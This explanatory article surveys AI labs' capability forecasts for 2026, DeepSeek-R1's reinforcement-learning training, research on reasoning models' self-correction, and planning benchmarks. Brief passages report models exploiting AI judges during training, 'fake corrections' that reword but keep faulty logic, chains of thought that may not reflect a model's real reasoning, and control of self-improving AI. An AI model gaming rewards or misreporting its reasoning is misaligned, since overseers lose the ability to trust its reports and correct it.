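# The capability thresholds AI laboratories expected to cross by 2026, and what reasoning models and agents have shown

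## What the laboratories said they would reach by 2026

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Between 2024 and 2026, the heads of these companies used personal essays, blog posts and, in Anthropic's case, a formal submission to the White House to describe what they expected their systems to be able to do by about the end of 2026. Their expectations ranged from software agents doing office work to machines with more intellectual ability than a Nobel laureate. As of early December 2026, most of these dates have arrived or are a few weeks off.

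Most of the statements are qualified with "may", "could" or "likely", but others, including Anthropic itself on one occasion, have repeated them without the qualifier. The speakers also use different terms for what they expect, and some never define theirs.

### Models, agents and thresholds

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers run an enormous body of writing through it and adjust its billions of internal numbers until it predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next. To answer a question, the program repeats this prediction, adding one piece at a time. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022, is a chat interface to such a model.

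A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Developers produce this behaviour with an extra round of training. The model attempts each problem many times, an automatic check picks out the correct attempts, and the training makes similar attempts more likely. The check might compare a number with the known answer or run code against its tests. This method, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, needs problems with answers that a computer can check, which helps explain why models improved so quickly at mathematics and programming.

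An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps with little or no human input. The model writes a command, for example to open a web page or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the text the model reads before writing its next command. This repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) writes that a chatbot can summarize a text or answer a question directly, while an agent can, in theory, take on much more complicated work.

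The harness is the software that runs this loop. It supplies the tools, controls how much of the earlier work stays in the model's context, and stores notes for the model when the text gets too long. A better harness can improve an agent's results with no change to the model, so any agent's score measures the model and the harness together.

Most scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare models on equal terms. Benchmarks have well-known weaknesses. Their makers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, some tasks may have leaked into a model's training data, and once the best models get nearly everything right, their scores no longer show which is better.

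"Threshold" has two meanings in this field, which people often confuse. It can mean a goal or forecast with a date, such as OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern by September 2026. It can also mean a level in a safety framework, the published policy in which a developer names dangerous capabilities and says what it will do when a model has them. Examples are OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability and Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI research. A company wants to reach its goals on time, but it sets no date for reaching a safety level and is supposed to have safeguards ready before a model gets there.

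Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though no definition is generally accepted. Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than people.

### The main models, 2023 to 2026

The table gives the month in which each model first appeared. Several of the 2026 models went only to selected customers at first.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and others |
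|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | | |
| June 2024 | | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | |
| September 2024 | o1 (preview; full version in December) | | |
| January–February 2025 | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
| April–May 2025 | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | | |
| November 2025 | | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
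| Spring 2026 | | Claude Mythos Preview | |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5 | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |

OpenAI's o1 brought reasoning models to a wide public, and nearly every later entry is a reasoning model. By autumn 2026, developers were also delaying systems. Anthropic said on 30 November that it would delay a new model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026) also noted recent delays at OpenAI.

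### Amodei and "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most quoted statement. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the good that AI might do, he wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but he allowed that it might arrive far later. He then put timing aside and assumed for the rest of the essay that powerful AI would come reasonably soon.

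Amodei dislikes the term AGI, so he defined "powerful AI" instead. He described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch. It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including video and the open internet, with more skill than the most capable humans. It can work on a task for hours, days or weeks, and ask for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The machines that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either separately or together. He summarized this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

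A system has to meet every item on this list, so a model that proved new theorems but lost track of a week-long project would fall short. Amodei allowed five to ten years for the large benefits to follow once such a system existed, because cells take time to grow, clinical trials take years, and some data does not exist yet.

Five months later his company, Anthropic, gave the US government a similar date. In a submission on 6 March 2025 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It also predicted, without hedging, that powerful AI will be built during the current administration, whose term ends in January 2029. Anthropic was arguing for policies that included tighter controls on chip exports and 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry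 by 2027, and a near date made its case more urgent.

The definition had also changed. In the submission, powerful AI has abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners, where Amodei had written "smarter". The submission also omits the millions of copies, the speed of 10 to 100 times a human's, and the requirement to outdo the most capable people at every kind of remote work. The new definition is closer to one excellent employee than to a country of geniuses. A system could plausibly meet the March 2025 definition and fail the October 2024 one, so whether powerful AI arrived on time could depend on which definition is used.

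Anthropic simplified its claim when it announced the submission on its website, writing "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The announcement changed "could" to "will" and "2027" to "early 2027", and cited Amodei's essay, which contains no such sentence. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* kept the caveat in its headline and described him as having, in effect, no clear timeline.

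In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei (2026) repeated the 2024 definition of powerful AI word for word. He wrote that it "could be as little as 1–2 years away", though it might also be "considerably further out". One to two years from then is January 2027 to January 2028, so his earliest date was up to a year later than before. He gave the odds in words, not numbers, as a "decent chance" of arrival within one to two years and "a very strong chance" within the next few.

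Dario Amodei bases his forecast on the scaling laws, which he and his Anthropic co-founders were among the first to document. These laws describe how AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training tasks. He thinks AI has improved steadily over the past decade, even as the public mood about it has changed repeatedly. If that continues, which he calls "not certain", AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. He thinks it will probably happen sooner, because AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up the development of new models. He says AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation by itself.

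A reader can accept the trend and still doubt the conclusion, because the scaling laws cover the skills that researchers know how to measure, while the forecast covers essentially everything people do. Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about how large that gap is.

In the months since, Amodei has talked less about when powerful AI will come and more about how to slow its arrival. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from about the middle of 2026, he wrote that in only four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In September he called the "exponential" pace a "warning sign", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). The same month, he argued that slowing down might allow "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability,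 which implies that he thought they had not yet done so, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026).

He made his two latest statements on 25 and 30 November. In the first, he conceded that it may be necessary to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, and said that it would not be safe to let Claude, Anthropic's model, do this alone. He did not say where the limit should lie, as the French news agency AFP noted in Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026). In the second, he wrote that "AI is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain" and asked Congress to stop developers from using their latest models to train new ones for 60 to 90 days, The Business Times reported. He did not announce in any of these remarks that powerful AI,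 as he defined it, had arrived.

### Altman on agents and new insights

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his predictions year by year. In *Reflections*, a post looking back on ChatGPT's first two years, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", but he did not explain that traditional understanding. He added that the first AI agents "may" start work alongside people in 2025 and make a real difference to what companies produce.

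The post went up on 6 January 2025. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) quoted the sentence correctly but opened by saying that agents "will" join the workforce by 2025. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, soon gave more detail in an interview that Newport quotes. He said ChatGPT would go from being a "super smart thing" to doing things in the real world for its users, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. It is much easier to check whether an agent can do these tasks than whether agents have changed the output of companies.

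In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman (2025) made a claim about each of three successive years, with decreasing confidence. He wrote that 2025 "has seen" agents that do real cognitive work, that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", and that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. He did not say whether a new step in a proof would count as a novel insight or only a discovery that specialists consider important. He also did not say how much human help the system could have.

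The essay also opens with the line "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Fortune's newsletter (2025) reported a heated debate about the line on social media and explained the event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Altman wrote more cautiously that existing tools would help researchers build better AI systems, calling this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He said it was not the same as an AI system updating its own code without people.

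Like Amodei, Altman talked about limits in the autumn of 2026. On 16 November he said that a cure for cancer would be a terrible sales pitch if it meant living like a labrador, pampered by machines and with no say over one's own future, AFP reported in Tahiti Infos. On 30 November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times. They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that reliably does what people want, if it were far enough beyond their understanding.

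### Hassabis and Musk

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has consistently named later dates and never tied a general claim about AI capability to 2026. Glenn Lockwood, who collects such predictions on his own website, lists him as expecting AGI to "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035. Lockwood quotes only those three words from Hassabis, and the same page changes Amodei's "powerful AI" to "superintelligence", so the range is safer to rely on than the wording. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025, Hassabis put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%.

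Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, made the boldest forecasts. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, who manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive in 2025, or at least within two years. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said it might arrive by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027.

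## DeepSeek-R1 and self-correction in reasoning models

Amodei's "powerful AI" would have to work on a single task for days or weeks, which it could hardly do without noticing and repairing its mistakes. OpenAI claimed the beginnings of this ability for o1, its first reasoning model. In its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024), the company wrote that o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" and to change its approach when the current one fails.

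OpenAI supported this with test scores. The AIME is a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. On average, GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that does not reason at length, solved 12% of the 2024 problems, and o1 solved 74%. o1's accuracy also rose steadily as OpenAI used more computing power to train it and to generate each answer. But a higher score doesn't show that a model corrects its mistakes, because it may make fewer. OpenAI did not publish its training method and hid o1's raw chain of thought from users, so outsiders couldn't tell which had happened.

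In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a model comparable to o1. R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems, against 79.2% for the full version of o1. DeepSeek described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which *Nature* later published, and let anyone download the model. Researchers who study self-correction have therefore mostly worked with R1 and smaller open models like it.

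### How DeepSeek trained the model

DeepSeek first built an experimental version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. It started from a model that had read a large body of web pages and books but had no training in answering questions. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The training software picks 32 questions with known answers, and the model writes 16 answers to each. The model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so the 16 answers differ.
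2. A program checks every answer. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The model can earn a second reward, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning and its answer between the correct markers.
3. The software compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely.

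DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these rounds, which comes to about 5.3 million answers. The advantage in step 3 is the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the rewards are):

advantage = (reward − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are right. Ignoring the formatting reward, the mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer scores (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. If only one of the eight were right, it would score +2.65, so the training pushes hardest towards rare successes. If seven were right, the single failure would score −2.65. When all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question,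 so the method needs problems that the model already solves some of the time.

DeepSeek calls this method Group Relative Policy Optimization. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older and widely used method, trains a second model of about the same size to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. That prediction is difficult when the model writing the answer may later contradict what it has written, and DeepSeek avoided the need for it by comparing each answer's reward with the group's average. DeepSeek also limited how much each round of training could change the model, and penalized the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

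Training assigns a single advantage to the whole response, including the reasoning before the result. The checker does not evaluate that reasoning, so a chain of thought that contains a false step but happens to end at the right number gets the same reinforcement as a flawless one.

DeepSeek left proofs out of its 26,000 mathematics questions because their correctness is hard to determine. It also chose not to use another AI model to judge answers to reasoning problems, because it had seen that models tend to find and exploit the judge's weaknesses during long training.

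R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one answer. For the public model, R1, DeepSeek had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, then used another model to rewrite more of it that way. DeepSeek trained R1 on these examples and then ran further rounds of reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language. It said the computing for all this cost about $294,000, excluding the cost of the starting model.

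### Why longer thinking improves accuracy

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so it can do very little if it has to answer at once. Writing out steps first gives it more computation, and each intermediate result stays in the text, where later steps can use it. The model can then break a hard problem into a series of easier ones and try a second approach when the first one fails.

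DeepSeek tested R1 and GPT-4o on 366 problems from 93 mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, with fewer than 7,000 on simple problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. The models also differ in other ways, so longer reasoning does not explain the whole gap.

Spending the extra computation on separate short answers helps much less. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 GPT-4o answers to each 2024 AIME problem, the score rose from 9.3% to 13.4%. DeepSeek says the gain is small because separate attempts can't build on one another. Reasoning models gain more from the same vote, which raised R1 from 79.8% to 86.7% and OpenAI's o1 from 74% to 83%. OpenAI raised o1's score to 93% by using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 answers.

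R1 solved 90% of the AIME problems at least once in 64 attempts at each, about ten points above its average for a single attempt. So R1 could solve about half of the problems it would be expected to miss on a given try. A model that reliably noticed its wrong answers and started again should be able to close much of that gap in one long attempt.

### Self-correction before reasoning models

In 2023, several groups reported that language models gave better answers after reviewing their own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced some of these gains to experiments that had used the known correct answers to decide when to stop reviewing. The process ended once the model's answer was right, so a review could fix a wrong answer but never spoil a right one.

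Huang and colleagues asked each model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again, without telling it whether it had been right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
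| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 2 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

When Huang and colleagues used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% and GPT-3.5's to 84.3%. They concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They tested every model except GPT-3.5 on only 200 questions, so GPT-4's fall amounts to 13 questions, but every model ended lower than it began when it had to revise without the correct answers.

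The wording of the request accounts for part of the loss in accuracy. Telling a model to report serious problems may lead it to find fault with correct answers. When Huang and colleagues asked Llama 2 only to verify its answer, its accuracy after one review fell by 4 percentage points instead of 18.5. None of the wordings they tried on GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 2 improved accuracy.

A year later, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to train self-correction directly (*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). They started from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 52.6% on 500 competition-style problems. When they asked it to check and rewrite its solutions, its score fell to 41.4%, because it changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8% of the problems and corrected a wrong one on only 4.6%.

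Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts did not teach the model to correct itself. The model learned to give its best answer first and leave it unchanged. On the training problems, that strategy earns as much reward as real correction, so training did not favour correction. Kumar and colleagues addressed this in two stages. They first trained the second attempt while holding the first close to the original model's behaviour, to keep the two from becoming copies of each other. They then trained both attempts together, adding a bonus to the second attempt's reward proportional to the change in reward from the first attempt to the second.

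If that constant is 2, for example, correcting a wrong answer on the second attempt scores 3, keeping a right answer scores 1, and changing a right answer to a wrong one scores −2. This scoring would seem to reward a model for getting the first answer wrong on purpose. That doesn't appear to have happened, because accuracy on the first attempt also rose.

The trained model scored 60.0% on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second, a gain of 4.4 points. Before training, its score had fallen by 11.2 points between attempts. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The trained model corrected only 14.5% of its wrong first answers. The method worked better on a set of programming problems, where a second model, trained from Gemini 1.0 Pro, scored 52.4% on its first attempt and 64.6% on its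 second.

### More re-checking in R1 and in a number game

DeepSeek did not reward R1-Zero for correcting itself, but as training went on, the model's reasoning increasingly looked as if it was doing so. The company counted ten words that suggest second thoughts, including "wait", "mistake", "retry" and "check". By the end of training, the model used them five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between rounds 4,000 and 7,000, and became far more frequent after round 8,000.

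DeepSeek interprets the growing use of words like "wait" as reflection that emerged without anyone teaching it. The word count is weak evidence for that, because R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer during training, and longer texts contain more of these words. At round 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, which may account for some of the late rise in "wait".

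DeepSeek also published an example that it called an "aha moment". Partway through solving an equation, the model writes "Wait, wait" and that it will go through the problem again, then squares both sides as it did the first time. That step was correct both times. DeepSeek omitted the lines in between, so the example doesn't show whether the model had made a mistake.

Not every model develops these habits. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models identically on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Alibaba's Qwen reached about 60% accuracy, and Meta's Llama reached about 30%.

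Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviours in what the models wrote:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- setting subgoals
- working backwards from the target

Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama before training. The researchers then showed Llama worked examples of the behaviours and repeated the reinforcement learning, and Llama caught up with Qwen. It did equally well when every example ended in a wrong answer, as long as the behaviours were there. When the examples contained only filler text of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30% to 35%, so extra length alone did not help it. The experiment covers only one game, and the training used two models of three billion parameters each, which is very small by current standards.

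This casts doubt on the idea that R1-Zero's self-checking originated in reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. DeepSeek notes that the base model's training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, with many worked solutions, as well as web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning seems more likely to have made an existing behavior much more common.

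### Whether reasoning models catch their own errors

Since R1, researchers have studied what re-checking accomplishes in the reasoning of newer models. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 answers from each of eight open reasoning models, including a later version of R1, on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to mark every point where the reasoning reached a possible final answer, and people who checked a sample agreed with 94% of the marks. Kang and colleagues counted everything after the first such answer as reflection.

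More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the text, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. This is consistent with DeepSeek's finding that R1 writes more on hard problems, because the extra text on those problems mostly comes before the first answer.

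The 2% figure understates how well the models repair mistakes, because most first answers on the easier sets are right and need no repair. If a model is right on 70 of 100 problems at first and on 73 at the end, reflection has repaired a net three of its 30 mistakes, which is a poor rate but well above zero. Kang and colleagues also did not count corrections a model makes before its first answer.

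Re-checks of intermediate steps are similar. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that 85% to 95% of the re-checks in a model's reasoning only confirmed what the model had already written, rather than finding an error and correcting it. These figures come from one small model, Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5 classifying the re-checks. At that rate, a chain of thought with 20 re-checks would still contain one to three real corrections, and one correction at the right place can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

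Self-correction is least effective when models check answers they have already given. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that when R1 reviewed its finished answers, it fixed only five wrong ones, all by correcting their formatting. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, fixed none and changed three right answers into wrong ones. The models mostly repeated their earlier reasoning, and they often started again without identifying what had gone wrong.

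These studies don't show whether the models miss their errors or notice them and fail to act. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), researchers planted a single error in a worked calculation and asked a small Qwen model to name the first wrong step. The model sometimes named the right step and otherwise tended to name a later one. So even a small model can sometimes find an error when the prompt implies there is one.

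Models often fail to correct an error even when they are told about it, though. In *FoE* (2026), researchers inserted a prompt into a model's reasoning to signal an early mistake. Models usually made a real correction if they were still on their first solution. If they had already moved on to a later attempt, 64.2% of their responses were fake corrections, which changed the wording but kept the faulty logic, and in another 31.1% they declined to correct anything. A model that has gone wrong and started over several times may therefore be much harder to correct than one on its first try, which matters most for agents on long tasks.

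Programs can check the answers to all of these problems, and developers train reasoning models on problems of this kind. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight leading models on a task without a single right answer. The models had to write valid scientific test questions under a set of rules, criticize their questions and then revise them. On the first attempt they produced about one valid question on average, and often none. Revision brought only modest gains, and reasoning models did no better than the others. This is what one would expect if the training teaches models to solve checkable problems but not to judge work in general.

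The evidence is one or two model generations old and comes largely from small open models, so the best systems of late 2026 may be better at correcting their mistakes. It does show that a higher score doesn't prove self-correction. Kang and colleagues also tested this by training two small models on worked solutions written by R1 and another reasoning model. They compared solutions cut off at the first possible answer with solutions that continued to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on the longer solutions scored about 4 points higher, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later reflection. Training on text full of re-checking had improved the small models' problem solving but had hardly taught them to correct mistakes.

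### What the chain of thought shows about an answer

The model uses its chain of thought to produce its answer, since each token depends on the text before it. Kang and colleagues found that when they cut the reasoning off at a possible answer and asked for a conclusion, the model gave that same answer more than 99.5% of the time. A reader can therefore see which answers the model considered and where it settled on one. A false step in the text is also a good reason to distrust the result.

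The reasoning text is much weaker evidence of why the model settled on its answer. DeepSeek's checker scored only the final result, not the reasoning, so R1's training never required an accurate account of how it reached an answer. A sentence such as "let me verify this" may introduce a real check or a repetition, and the fake corrections in *FoE* look real until someone follows the logic. A model can also check its work without saying so. Late in the Countdown training, Qwen stopped writing that a result was too high and tried one combination after another until it found the right one.

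The tone of the reasoning is even less informative. R1 writes in the first person, as if thinking aloud, because DeepSeek trained it on text rewritten in that style. The company warns that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and attributes it mainly to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" rather than human-like intelligence.

OpenAI also hopes to monitor the chain of thought for signs that a model is manipulating its user, which works only if the text is, in its words, "faithful and legible". OpenAI said it therefore could not train its rules or its users' preferences into the raw reasoning, and gave this as one reason for hiding it. DeepSeek did train for readability, and its reward for staying in one language slightly lowered performance. Users of o1 see only a model-written summary, so they can't check the full reasoning, which R1's users can at least read.

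## Planning tests from block stacking to ARC-AGI-3

A model that rarely repairs its own mistakes could still finish a long task if it planned well enough to avoid them. Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting position to a goal, when each action changes what can happen next. Researchers usually test it with puzzles and games, because a program can check every move and generate as many new problems as needed.

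Language models' training data covers most well-known puzzles, though, so a model that produces the right moves may only be repeating a solution it was trained on. Researchers have tried to rule this out by changing a puzzle's words, making it longer and, more recently, building games that nobody has written about.

### Block stacking under other names

Blocksworld is one of the oldest problems in AI research. Several blocks stand on a table, some on top of others, and a hand has to rearrange them to match a goal. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another or lift one off a stack. It holds one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top of it.

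Even a small problem can require looking ahead. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B is alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Clearing A and stacking it on B right away meets half the goal, but A then has to come off again so that B can go on C. The shortest plan takes six actions: lift C off A, put C on the table, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, and stack it on B.

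Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues turned problems like this into a benchmark with *PlanBench* (2022). GPT-4 did better than the older model they tried but still failed most of the block-stacking tests. They concluded that language models were "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change".

The group also uses a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the logic and changes the words. Picking up a block becomes "Attack", and the other three actions become "Feast", "Succumb" and "Overcome". A pick-up is allowed if nothing is on the block, the block is on the table and the hand is empty, conditions that the disguised rules call "Province", "Planet" and "Harmony". Holding the block becomes "Pain". The prompts in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) include the complete rules, so the model has all the information it needs to plan. A conventional planning program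 does equally well on both versions because it treats the names as arbitrary labels.

The group tested o1-preview, the first public version of OpenAI's o1, soon after its release, and published the results in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). The model solved 97.8% of 600 ordinary problems, which had three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 actions. It solved 52.8% of the disguised problems, and 37.3% when the researchers replaced the misleading words with random ones. Earlier models had solved a few percent of the disguised problems and none of the randomized ones. On a second kind of planning problem, with more possible moves at each step, o1-preview solved 94% of the problems in ordinary words and 52% of the disguised ones.

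The logic is identical in every version, so the 45-point drop must come from the words, which means much of o1's success with ordinary blocks depended on familiar language. But o1 can't have memorized plans written in random words, so its 37.3% score on those is good evidence that it could work from the rules alone, though unreliably.

Misleading words can cause difficulties unrelated to planning. Google's safety filter blocked a response from Gemini 1.5 Pro to a disguised problem, rating the risk of dangerous content as medium, presumably because of words like "Attack". The randomized version avoids this issue, and o1 did worse on it than on the misleading version.

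The researchers also wrote 110 harder problems in ordinary words, with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of 20 to 40 actions. o1-preview solved only about a quarter of them. Occasional slips at a constant rate would not explain such a large drop. Even if each of the 600 easier problems had needed only two actions, a 97.8% success rate would mean getting about 98.9% of actions right. At that rate, the model would complete a 40-action plan about 64% of the time. The harder problems also have more blocks, which means more choices at each step.

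A search program solves a harder problem by examining more positions, but the number of reasoning tokens o1-preview used did not track the number of positions such a program would have to examine. This also suggests that o1-preview was not searching systematically, although a good planner might show the same pattern if it found shortcuts that a search program lacks.

### The Tower of Hanoi and *The Illusion of Thinking*

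In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. The most discussed was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player must move a stack of disks, largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one.

To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it again. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

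M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

which works out to 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks need 7 moves, 8 disks need 255 and 10 disks need 1,023. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer without making the rule any more complicated.

Shojaee and colleagues asked the models to write out every move. The models solved small towers, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. They also wrote less reasoning on the largest puzzles, where one might expect more. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. Shojaee's group at Apple took these results as evidence of a basic limit on how reasoning models cope with complexity, and many readers took them as proof that the models do not reason at all.

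One objection was that the models reached their output limits before they could finish. At roughly ten tokens per move, 15 disks need about 328,000 tokens. DeepSeek limited R1-Zero's answers to 65,536 tokens during training. A limit of that size would rule out 13 disks or more, whatever the model's ability, but 8 disks would need only about 2,550 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues left out puzzles with more than 12 disks for this reason. They also found that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with 10. The output limit therefore does not explain the collapse they reported.

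Another objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Some configurations have no solution. For instance, six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three. Apple had counted the models' answers to these as failures. The objection is correct, and the results for those configurations are not evidence about the models' reasoning.

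*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both experiments. The models solved River Crossing problems with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still failed at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them solve the puzzle a few moves at a time.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead asked models to write a short Lua program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. It reports "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, each using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The test was preliminary, and the paper leaves full experiments to future work. The Tower of Hanoi is also a standard programming exercise, so a correct program shows that the model knows the procedure, which it may well have memorized.

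The paper argues more convincingly that the number of moves in a solution is a poor measure of how hard the solution is to find. A player can solve any Tower of Hanoi by moving the smallest disk every second turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and making the only other legal move in between, so each decision is simple. A block-stacking problem may need far fewer moves and still be harder, because many actions are possible at each step and most of them don't help. This would explain how a model could get 100 Hanoi moves right and fail at a much shorter plan.

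Apple's finding still shows that the reasoning models of mid-2025 could not reliably carry out a long procedure by hand, even one they knew. To finish 255 moves correctly half the time, a model can make a mistake on only about 1 move in 370, and for 1,023 moves, only about 1 in 1,480. A model that fully understood the puzzle could still fall short of that standard, so the collapse is weak evidence about planning. It matters more for agents, which may also have to get hundreds of steps right, although they can usually write and run a program for the repetitive ones.

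### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests try to use only unfamiliar material. François Chollet introduced the first in 2019 and later co-founded ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them. In the first two versions, a model studies a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year, explains that static puzzles test only static reasoning, while games also require exploration, memory and working out the goal.

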